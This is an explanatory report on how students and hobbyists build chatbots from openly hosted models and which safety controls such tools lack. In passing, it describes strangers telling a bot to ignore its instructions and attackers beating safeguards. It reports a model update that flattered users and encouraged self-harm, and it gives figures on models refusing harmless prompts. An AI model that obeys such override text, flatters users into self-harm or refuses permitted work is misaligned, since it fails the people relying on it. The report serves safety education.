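# Text tools built by non-specialists from openly hosted AI models, and their safety

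## What is an openly hosted model, and who builds with one?

An openly hosted model is an AI model on a public website where anyone can download it or send it requests. Many of these models generate text, and students, hobbyists and other non-specialists use them to build chatbots, story writers, homework helpers and summarizers, often with a few lines of code and no budget. Hugging Face has been the main website for sharing such models since 2019.

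A company that sells access to a chatbot normally adds filters and monitoring, and employs staff to handle complaints. Someone who builds a tool from an openly hosted model (the builder, from here on) gets only the model and must supply the rest or do without it.

### From parameters to a running model

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters, or more commonly weights. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Training sets these numbers using software that has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The software repeats this across an enormous quantity of writing.

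Inference means running the finished model. The computer passes the user's text through the parameters, gets a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't change the model file. Content filters, logs and age checks are separate programs that somebody has to add.

A base model has learned only to continue text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example requests with good answers. They usually include some refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Platforms host both kinds, often under names that differ by a single word.

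Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so a hobbyist can afford it. For example, a few thousand lines of dialogue can give a small model a particular character's voice. A model's refusals depend on the same parameters as the rest of its behavior, so further training can change them too.

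Quantization makes a model fit on smaller hardware by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than a consumer graphics card has. At four bits per parameter, the same model needs about 15 gigabytes plus some overhead, but loses some precision. The quantized versions of Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model of about this size from August 2026, take up less than 20 gigabytes, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. Many quantized models come as GGUF files, which free programs such as llama.cpp can run on a laptop.

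### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. People often call these models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more. Its separate definition for AI, listed at version 1.0 on its page for *ATO 2026* (2026), requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To meet it, the developer must publish the parameters, the code and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a comparable system.

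Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Outside that group, the American research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes training data along with its weights, and Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2025 was the first year in which open-weight models without disclosed training data were downloaded more than models that meet the Initiative's definition.

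The missing training data makes little difference to a beginner at first, because the model runs without it, but it matters when something goes wrong. If a chatbot recites someone's home address or favours one side of a political dispute, its builder can't search the training data for the cause. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative argues that without data and code, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream.

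A downloadable model may still carry licence conditions. Among models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports that 81% of the 178 Chinese models carry one of two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow modification, redistribution and commercial use. It reports that 29% of the American models carry one of these licences, 41% have custom terms, and 30% state no clear licence.

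### What a hosting platform provides

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, which its *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder. Programmers keep code in the same kind of folder, which lets anyone see what changed and when. The repository holds the parameter files and usually a model card, a page where the developer describes the model's intended use, limits and licence. Datasets are stored in repositories too.

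The platform also hosts Spaces, which are small web applications, usually a page with a text box where visitors try out a model in their browser. A Space is the quickest way for a student to turn a model into a public tool, because it has a web address as soon as it goes up. Builders who want to use a model in their own program can, instead of downloading it, send requests over the internet to a company that runs it, free within limits or for a fee. For those who prefer to use their own machine, Hugging Face (2026) added a filter in June 2026 that shows only the models that fit a given graphics card, processor or Apple chip.

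Ollama, another common starting point, is primarily a program for running models on one's own computer, whereas Hugging Face is primarily a public library with a place to exhibit finished tools. One command downloads a model, usually already quantized, from Ollama's own registry, which is smaller than Hugging Face's library. The download can take some minutes for a file of several gigabytes, and then the user can type to the model. Ollama can also run GGUF files from Hugging Face. The difference affects safety mainly through visibility, because Hugging Face can inspect or take down a Space on its servers, but a model running under Ollama on the user's own computer is outside that oversight.

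### How big is it?

The most quoted figures come from Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Hugging Face's own quarterly reports differ somewhat. The spring edition (Hugging Face, 2026) covers 2025. 华尔街见闻 describes the summer edition, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the autumn one in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The front page of Hugging Face's documentation gives different totals again.

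| Count | Users | Models | Datasets | Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, for 2025 | 13 million | over 2 million | over 500,000 | not given |
| Summer 2026, via 华尔街见闻 | not given | 2.96 million | over 1 million | 1.44 million |
| Huang, September 2026 | over 18 million | over 3 million | over 500,000 | over 1 million |
| Autumn 2026, via 凤凰网 | not given | over 3 million | 1 million | 1.5 million |
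| Hugging Face documentation, undated | not given | over 2 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from counts taken at different times. *State of Open Models in 2026*, by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, reports one million Spaces in January 2026 and 711,000 datasets, so Huang's totals for both were probably out of date when Nvidia published them. The most reliable figure is the number of models, which is about three million and has risen fast. According to the data site AI World, the first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second took 335.

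Hardly anyone uses most of these models. In the summer figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their whole existence, while 1.5% of repositories, or roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The top is narrower still: Hugging Face's spring report credits the 200 most popular models with 49.6% of downloads. (That report also puts only about half of all models under 200 downloads. Even if every model added since then had gone unused, the share could have reached only about two thirds by summer, so the two editions must count differently.)

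The popular models are also small. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1%, though theCUBE Research notes that these figures cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. According to Hugging Face, models of a few hundred million parameters are mostly used for tasks such as search, tagging and document processing, while the models people use for coding and reasoning tend to start in the single-digit billions. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. It cannot hold a conversation, but turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare their meanings.

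The part of the platform that matters for text tools is therefore much smaller than the headline totals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, from which other people make the many thousands of variants. Use of GGUF, a format mainly for running models locally, may be a better sign of ordinary people running text generators. The number of repositories that declare support for GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 21.5% for all model repositories. GGUF versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, get about 39.6 million downloads a month.

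### Why downloads do not count people

Download counts record how often a model's files are retrieved, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. They can overstate how many people use a model, because one programmer whose automated tests fetch it again on every run can generate thousands of downloads. Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the counts for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a single download can serve a website with ten thousand visitors, and people who use a model through an inference service download nothing.

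Organizations also differ in what they count. Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads for Qwen in the same week that Hugging Face reported 2,045 million. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba's number covers all platforms, while Hugging Face's covers its own site for 2026. The gap is proportionally wider for models derived from Qwen, with Alibaba counting more than 300,000 and Hugging Face 151,448. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's download figures leave out private deployments and models that people obtain elsewhere. They would therefore miss a classroom that installs everything through Ollama's registry.

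The method of counting can matter more than any of this. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models and finds 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, barely more than the public counter recorded for Qwen alone in seven months of 2026. The study used internal, deduplicated data, which presumably explains much of the difference, though growth must explain some. Download figures are useful for comparing models counted in the same way over the same period, but they are close to worthless as estimates of how many people use a model.

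### Who builds?

The usual evidence that amateurs now matter comes from Longpre and colleagues, whose results Hugging Face repeats in its spring report. Models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These percentages show who published the downloaded models, not who downloaded them. Many of the independent developers are intermediaries who take a company's model, quantize or adapt it, and upload the result.

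These intermediaries still matter a good deal to beginners. According to *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team made 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the platform. Someone who searches for a version of Qwen that fits a laptop will therefore very probably get a file from a stranger, who may have changed how the model behaves. theCUBE Research advises companies to test quantized versions separately, because their behaviour and security can differ from the original's, but few hobbyists will do that.

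Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's instructions, now search for models, upload datasets and create Spaces themselves. In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from a client that identified itself as an agent, 凤凰网 reports, and the number of Spaces created by such clients rose from about 3,000 in April to 6,500 in September. The platform gained some 63,000 Spaces a month in the first seven months of the year, so agents' share of new Spaces may be around a tenth. The share could well be higher, since an agent that does not identify itself is counted as a human.

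Agents' share of the platform's total traffic is unknown because Hugging Face publishes only how agent traffic divides among products. In July, Anthropic's Claude Code made 44.4% of these requests and OpenAI's Codex 20.8%, while nearly a quarter came from tools that Hugging Face could not identify. The data cover a single Python library and rely on a label that the software attaches to its own requests. The shares also vary widely from month to month. Claude Code's share was 67.8% in April and 6.4% in May, though Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the introduction of the label more than actual use. Still, it seems clear that a person can now ask for a chatbot in one sentence and receive a working one without choosing the model or reading its card.

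None of these figures counts students or hobbyists separately. The "unaffiliated" category includes a student with one upload, a freelance consultant and a volunteer whose quantized files run inside large companies. Huang's figure of 18 million users includes people at the more than 200,000 companies that he says use the platform. The number of Spaces is the closest to a count of publicly available tools, but it counts an abandoned class exercise the same as a chatbot with daily visitors.

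## How does a beginner turn a hosted model into a text tool?

A student who wants to put a homework-help chatbot on the web needs a free Hugging Face account and one file of Python code. The student creates a new Space and chooses Gradio, a Python library that builds web pages for trying out AI models. The student also creates an access token, a long password that lets a program send requests on the account's behalf, and saves it in the Space's settings as a "secret" named HF_TOKEN. What remains is a file named app.py, which Hugging Face runs whenever the Space starts. Sixteen lines are enough:

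```python
from huggingface_hub import InferenceClient
import gradio as gr

model = InferenceClient("openai/gpt-oss-20b")
RULES = "You help teenagers with homework. Give hints and explain steps, not final answers."

def text_of(content):
    if isinstance(content, str):
        return content
    return " ".join(part.get("text", "") for part in content)

def respond(message, history):
    chat = [{"role": "system", "content": RULES}]
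    for turn in history:
        chat.append({"role": turn["role"], "content": text_of(turn["content"])})
    chat.append({"role": "user", "content": message})
    answer = model.chat_completion(chat, max_tokens=1000)
    return answer.choices[0].message.content

gr.ChatInterface(respond, title="Homework helper").launch()
```

### What each line does

The first two lines load Hugging Face's library for reaching hosted models and Gradio's library for drawing the page. The third sets the model to gpt-oss-20b, an instruction-tuned open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. To switch to another hosted chat model, the student changes the name between the quotation marks. `InferenceClient` sends each request to a company that runs the model, so the Space never downloads it, and identifies the student by the token stored under HF_TOKEN. The token belongs in the settings because anyone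 can read the code of a public Space.

`RULES` holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program places before the visitor's messages. Developers train instruction-tuned models to give such instructions extra weight, but nothing in the program forces the model to follow them, so a persistent visitor may still get the final answer to question 4.

Gradio runs the function `respond` each time a visitor sends a message, passing it the new message and then the earlier conversation. Gradio's guide warns that the order of these two inputs matters, but their names do not. The program needs the earlier conversation because the model retains nothing between requests. `respond` therefore sends the system prompt, every earlier message labeled with who wrote it, and the new message. Each message costs more as the chat grows because the program has to send more text.

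The function `text_of` handles a change in Gradio. Version 6 passes the chat history as labelled entries, whereas older versions used pairs, as TheCoatlessProfessor notes in *Gradio Cheatsheet*. Each entry's content is now a list of parts, so that a message can include a file as well as text. Some text-only models accept only plain text, so `text_of` converts the list to plain text. A program written for the older format may answer the first message, when the history is still empty, and crash on the second. Beginners who copy old tutorials often run into this kind of problem.

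`chat_completion` sends the request. `max_tokens` caps the reply at 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Models such as gpt-oss write out their reasoning before the answer, and the reasoning counts towards the cap, so a very low value can leave the visitor with a partial answer or none. The next line extracts the text of the reply. The last line builds a page with a text box and a conversation window, connects it to `respond` and starts it.

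Within a few minutes, the Space has a working chatbot at a web address. The program doesn't check what visitors type or what the model writes back.

### The classroom version

Kode With Klossy, a free programme that teaches programming to young women and gender-expansive youth, has its AI students build very similar tools at summer camp. Their final projects are Spaces in the programme's Hugging Face organisation.

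Students in Kode With Klossy's *Chatbot Lab* start with a bot that involves no AI. They create a Space, skip the description and the licence "for now", keep the free hardware and set the visibility to public. Their first program repeats whatever the visitor types. They then change it to answer "Yes" or "No" at random, and finish with a Magic 8 Ball, which only tells fortunes, so publishing it without a description is harmless.

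In the next lesson, students connect the same Space to a language model, Microsoft's phi-4. The page is therefore already public when they add the model, and no step has them revisit the visibility setting or the empty description. Kode With Klossy's finished program is about a dozen lines long and has the same structure as the one above, with a cap of 100 tokens and a system prompt for a friendly chatbot. Students then give the bot a role, such as fitness coach, study buddy or career counselor, and test it with three to five questions. One sample system prompt describes a patient homework helper that never gives direct answers.

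The later lessons treat safety mainly as a matter of accuracy. Kode With Klossy's semantic search lesson has students split a document into passages, turn each passage into a list of 384 numbers and find the passages closest in meaning to a question. The final project gives the model those passages along with the question, which makes invented answers less likely. Kode With Klossy's *Capstone Project* lists guardrails for handling questions unrelated to the document as an optional improvement, alongside page layout and example questions. The lessons include no exercise on how the bot should respond to an abusive message or to a visitor who writes that they want to hurt themselves. An instructor may well raise this, but the Space can stay online after the camp ends.

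The lesson also has students create a "write" token, which can change the models and Spaces in their account as well as call models. A fine-grained token limited to calling models would run the same chatbot and do less damage if it leaked. *Critical AI Prompt Battle*, a tutorial by Ciston, Martinez and Atairu for the JavaScript library p5.js, also uses a write token and has readers paste it directly into code that runs in the browser. Anyone who opens a shared copy of the sketch can read and use the token.

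Their tutorial goes further than the camp's lessons in another respect, because its whole purpose is to test a model for bias. Readers write a sentence with a blank, fill the blank with different kinds of people and compare the results. In one example, the model made the woman a nurse, the man a doctor and the non-binary person a nurse whom it then called "she". The builder of a homework bot could run the same kind of test in ten minutes, without new code, by asking for the same career advice for students with different names. Ciston and colleagues also advise labelling everything a model produces as AI-generated.

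### Five routes to the same chatbot

A Space that calls a hosted model is one of several ways to build the homework helper. They differ in cost, effort, and who sees what the student types.

| Route | Code | Cost | Where the text goes | Who can reach the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space calling a hosted model | about 16 lines | free page; a small free allowance of requests, then a fee | Hugging Face, then the company that runs the model | anyone, if the Space is public |
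| Model loaded in a notebook | about 10 lines | free for limited sessions | the notebook company's computer | the builder, or anyone with a temporary link |
| Local runner such as Ollama | one command | the computer and its electricity | nowhere else | people at that computer, unless the builder opens it to a network |
| No-code template | none | free, or hourly rent for a graphics card | Hugging Face, and sometimes a chat database or another company | depends on the Space's visibility |
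| Coding agent | none by hand | the agent's fee, plus the cost of the route it picks | the builder's request goes to the agent's company; visitors' text follows the chosen route | depends on what the agent sets up |

A notebook is a web page that runs code in steps on a remote computer, and Google Colab is the usual free one. The builder loads the model's parameters into the notebook's memory instead of sending requests to another company. The code can be very short. Coda's *Creating a Simple AI Language Model on Hugging Face Spaces* loads a model with one line and connects it to a text box. The tutorial uses GPT-2, a base model from 2019 that was not trained to answer questions or refuse them. A tutorial's choice of model goes out of date along with its code, and a beginner has little reason to notice.

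Programs run in notebooks or on home computers are private by default. DevPath's *Deploying Our Chatbot to Hugging Face* explains that if the builder adds `share=True` to the launch line, Gradio creates a temporary public address that leads to the program on the builder's machine and works for as long as the program keeps running. This makes it easy to show a bot to a friend, but strangers could also be using it within a minute, even if it was built for one person.

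Running the model locally is best for privacy, since a question about a failed exam or a family problem never leaves the laptop. Ollama's single command opens only a text window, but one more line of Python adds a web page, because Gradio has a ready-made function for connecting to Ollama. The server normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but some builders open it to the internet, and a later section describes the results.

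No-code templates have existed for years. Hugging Face's *Non-engineers guide* (2023), written by an employee who was not an engineer, shows how to train and publish a chatbot entirely by clicking. The reader fine-tunes Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of example instructions, then opens the result in a chat template. One commenter complained that the guide was already out of date, so it is better read as history than as instructions. The guide starts from the base model rather than the version Meta had trained for safe conversation, so any refusals in the finished bot would have had to come from Alpaca. The template also creates a database for the chat logs unless the builder supplies one. Today the form for creating a Space offers a chatbot template, but Kode With Klossy's students skip it because they are there to learn to code.

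A coding agent can build and publish the homework helper from a one-sentence request. Someone who clicks through the form by hand sees the word "public" on the screen, while someone using an agent may never see it. But the builder can also ask for a content filter or a warning to visitors in the same sentence. An agent may therefore be the safest of the five routes for a person who knows what to ask for, but it is probably the least safe for one who doesn't.

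### Will the model fit?

For the notebook and local routes, the first obstacle is memory. The parameters take up

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so a model with eight billion parameters needs 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB at 16 bits, and 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB at four bits. Real four-bit files are usually a little larger, closer to 5 GB for this size, because the common formats keep some of the parameters at higher precision.

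The program also needs working memory. For every token in the conversation so far, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The amount depends on the model's design. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token at two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 1 GB. One at the model's maximum of about 128,000 tokens takes about 17 GB, four times as much as the four-bit parameters. A student who pastes a whole textbook into a laptop chatbot can run out of memory even if the text is within the maximum listed on the model card.

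An eight-billion-parameter model at four bits thus needs 5 to 6 GB of memory for an ordinary chat. A laptop with 16 GB can run it, but one with 8 GB will struggle because the operating system and a browser already take several gigabytes. At 16 bits, the parameters alone would take up all of the larger laptop's memory.

The free services have similar limits. In 2025 the free hardware for a Space had 16 GB of memory, two processor cores and no graphics card, while Colab's free sessions usually came with a graphics card that had about 15 GB of memory available. Both can hold the four-bit version but not the 16-bit one. The 2023 guide recommended renting a card with 24 GB to run a seven-billion-parameter model, which is enough for the 14 GB of parameters and some working memory.

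A model that fits in memory can still be slow. To produce one token, the computer has to read nearly all the parameters of a model like Llama 3.1 from memory. A laptop that reads 60 GB per second can go through a 4 GB file at most 15 times a second, so an explanation of 300 tokens takes at least 20 seconds. The two cores of a free Space would be slower still, and a class of thirty would have to queue. This is probably the main reason beginners' lessons send requests to a hosted model and use the Space only to display a page. The example program can use a 20-billion-parameter model on free hardware because the model runs elsewhere.

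### Choosing a model

Most beginners start with the model their tutorial uses. Ciston and colleagues switch models halfway through theirs "just for fun", and Kode With Klossy suggests swapping models as an exercise. Changing the model name replaces all of the bot's refusal training, even though the page looks the same.

A student who searches the platform instead can sort models by downloads or likes, filter them by size and look for a word such as "instruct" or "chat" in the name. Some models are gated, meaning the developer must approve each user before they can download anything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads from the pages of 38 popular models and found that access requests were the most common topic for text models, with 69 of 331 threads. Most of these requests concerned Meta's Llama models. Some users waited for days, and one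 rejected user wondered whether it was because they had written "independent researcher" on the form. A student on a deadline will probably pick an ungated model, which may be a stranger's copy of a gated one.

Only four of the 662 threads concerned bias or content moderation, and two of those were about moderation policies, which users mainly found too strict. The low count may partly reflect that people post in these forums when something breaks, and a missing filter doesn't produce an error message. Still, it suggests that builders who rely on the forums will learn a lot about memory, broken example code and access forms, and very little about safety.

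A careful beginner would next look at the model card. Researchers' counts of what these cards contain depend heavily on which models they include. Across Hugging Face as a whole, few models have much documentation. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a count by Stalnaker and colleagues in which 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 7.1% of 1.92 million models name a training dataset in their metadata, the structured labels that the platform uses for search.

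Models that people use are better documented. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic documentation tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found a licence for 73% of them and a dataset for 39%. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Nearly all had a card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 183 cards (36.6%) contained any of the study's keywords for harmful bias.

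Two smaller studies looked at the quality of the text. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual review of 500 cards, of which nearly 68% had no information about training data and about 74% had none about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on 100 cards, of which about 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially.

| Study | Models | Licence stated | Training data described | Bias or safety covered |
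|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues, via *Studying AI Act Mentions* | Hugging Face models generally | 37.8% | not given | not given |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1.92 million | not given | 7.1% | not given |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 73% | 39% | not given |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500, read by hand | not given | about 32% | not given |
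| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | not given | not given | safety about 65%, bias about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | 85.0% | not given | safety fields 75.2%, bias keywords 36.6% |

The columns don't measure quite the same things. A dataset label counts as documentation even if it lists only the small set used for fine-tuning and omits the trillions of words the model learned from first. A keyword count includes cards that mention bias only in passing. Both errors make the documentation look better than it is. The counts can also understate documentation, since a developer may describe the training data in a linked paper that a search of labels would miss.

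A model's popularity is a poor guide to how much safety information its card contains. Popular models do tend to have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 that had passed their filters. Cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%, and the popular models' cards also had more code examples. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an earlier analysis of some 32,000 cards, also found that heavily downloaded models had longer cards. But among their top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

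These results are compatible. A long model card with good example code helps people run a model, and people download models they can run. Hardly anyone chooses a model for its section on bias, so developers get little reward for writing one. A beginner who takes the most downloaded model will probably get working instructions, but will have to look elsewhere for information on how it behaves with teenagers.

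Even a card that covers safety may not help much. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers, such as a statement that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions under which the safety training fails. For the builder of a homework bot, such a sentence gives no way to choose between two models. Usage rules are also easy to miss. Only 21.2% of the top 500 came with an acceptable use policy, a list of things the developer forbids. Alibaba has published one for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the cards or licences, so a student could read both in full and never learn that it exists. (What a licence obliges the student to do is a question for the section on the law.)

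### What the defaults have decided

By the time the homework helper's status label turns green, its builder has made several safety decisions, most of them by leaving a setting unchanged.

| Question | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Who can use it? | In the classroom version, anyone of any age who has the address |
| Can other programs use it? | Yes, because Gradio adds a route for them automatically |
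| Whose account pays? | The builder's, since every request carries the builder's token |
| Which company processes the text? | One that Hugging Face's library picks from those serving the model |
| What do visitors learn about the tool? | Its title |
| What does it refuse? | Whatever the model's developer trained it to refuse |
| Does the builder see the conversations? | No |

A beginner can easily overlook the route for other programs. Gradio names it after the function, so the homework helper answers at `/respond`, and a stranger's script can send it thousands of messages without opening the page. Each message uses up some of the builder's allowance, and when it runs out, the bot stops working or the builder starts to pay. A stranger could also use the bot as a free general-purpose model by asking it to ignore its instructions about homework.

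The program above shows visitors only the words "Homework helper". It doesn't show the model's name or any notice that answers may be wrong or that students' questions go to another company. Gradio's one-line `description` setting would put such a notice above the chat. Kode With Klossy suggests adding a description as an exercise. It also points out that the README file, where a student might put a warning, is visible only to people who open the project's files.

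The last row of the table involves a trade-off between protecting visitors' privacy and finding out about harmful answers. By default, Gradio doesn't save conversations for the builder, which helps protect teenagers who type in personal details along with their algebra questions, though the company running the model may keep its own records. One setting lets visitors mark answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Gradio then saves the marked answer and the entire conversation to a file in the app's folder, so the builder is storing other people's chats. If the setting is off, the builder will usually hear about a harmful answer only if a visitor complains, and the page has no address for complaints.

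## Which safety controls does such a tool usually lack?

A message to a large commercial chatbot typically passes through about nine safety controls, most of them outside the model. The homework helper from the previous section has little more than the model and a short system prompt. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl stops doing algebra and types: "How can I lose ten kilos before the school dance in two weeks?"

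### Through a commercial chatbot

Such a tool usually lacks the account and age checks that ChatGPT applies before a user types anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The software's inputs include how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, patterns of use and any age the owner has stated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the software estimates to be under 18, automatically gets a version with stronger protections and more parental controls. An adult given this version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

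The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the safeguards for minors block content including graphic violence, sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and extreme beauty standards. The girl's question is close to the topic of extreme beauty standards, and an adult who asked it could reasonably get a different answer. The age estimate may well be wrong for a new account with little history.

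A rate limit caps how many messages one account can send in a given time. It has no effect on a single question about dieting, but it slows down a person or a script trying hundreds of wordings to get past a refusal. It does little against skilled attackers, because they need few attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, and an ordinary user sends that many messages in an evening.

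An input filter, which is a separate program that classifies text, checks the question and can block or flag it. The company's system prompt goes in front of the question, and the model, which has been trained to refuse some requests, writes an answer. An output filter then checks the answer and can block it if the model should not have given it.

Three more controls work after the answer appears. The company keeps logs, which let staff or software notice patterns that no single message shows, such as a teenager asking about food every night. Users can report a bad answer. The company can also change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively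 and encouraged self-harm. The paper contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the homework helper's, which OpenAI cannot recall from the people who downloaded it.

Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement defence in depth. Every layer fails sometimes, but a harmful answer has to get past all of them. If three layers each missed one harmful answer in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get through. The mistakes are probably related, since unusual wording that gets past one classifier is likely to get past another, so more would get through than that, though several layers still protect much better than one.

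### Through the homework helper

The public Space applies almost none of these controls to the girl's question. The program adds the system prompt to her question and sends both to a company that runs gpt-oss-20b. The prompt doesn't mention health, although its first sentence, "You help teenagers with homework", gives the model a hint about the visitor's age. The answer depends on how OpenAI trained the model to handle questions about dieting.

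The company that runs the model might add its own filter, but the builder can't count on it. The code doesn't request one, and because Hugging Face's library picks the company, the same question sent on different days may go to companies with different policies. To find out whether there is a filter, the builder has to name one company in the code and read its documentation.

| Control | Space calling a hosted model | Notebook with a public link | Local runner | Can the builder restore it? |
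|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age check | none if the Space is public | none | none beyond access to the computer | sign-in yes, age estimates hardly |
| Rate limit | only the allowance that all visitors share | only the speed of the machine | only the speed of the computer | yes |
| Input filter | none in the program; the company running the model may have one | none | none | yes, with a guard model |
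| System prompt | two sentences about homework | only if the builder writes one | a default at most, unless the builder writes one | yes |
| Refusal training | whatever the chosen model has | the same | the same, possibly altered by quantization | mainly by choosing another model |
| Output filter | none in the program; the company running the model may have one | none | none | yes, with a guard model |
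| Logs and abuse review | the company may keep logs; the builder has none | none | none | logs yes, at a cost to privacy; review only as time allows |
| User reporting | none in the chat | none | none, though the user may know the builder | yes |
| Update or withdrawal | builder can change or delete the Space | tool stops when the session ends | each copy stays until its owner deletes it | for the builder's own tool only |

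Tools made with no-code templates and coding agents fall into one of these columns. The no-code template from 2023 saved conversations to a database by default, so its builder would have had a record of the girl's question, but logs only protect users if someone reads them. A coding agent can add most of the missing controls but probably won't unless asked.

A guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, can provide the two filters listed in the table. A later section covers how well that works. A hobbyist working alone can't close some of the other gaps, because they have no staff to read reports at night and no record of account activity for estimating users' ages.

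### How much protection is left?

Whichever route the builder takes, most of the remaining protection comes from the model's refusal training. The strength of that training varies greatly among models that look alike on a hosting platform.

The largest difference in safety is between base models and instruction-tuned ones. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model that Ai2 publishes at several stages of its training. They used SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests that ranges from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and had another AI model judge the answers. The base model gave harmful help on 39.0% of the requests, and the finished instruction-tuned version did so on 3.9%. On a second test, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4% and 9.8%.

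Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a set of older base models refused 48%, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One possible reason is that newer training text from the web contains refusals written by ChatGPT. GPT-2 came out in 2019, before ChatGPT, so it can't have learned from these. A base model may also seem safe partly because its output is too muddled to be useful.

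The word "instruct" in a model's name doesn't settle the matter either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 instruction-tuned open-weight models through four sets of prompts and counted both kinds of mistake, with these results for four of the smaller models on one set:

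| Model | Harmful answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

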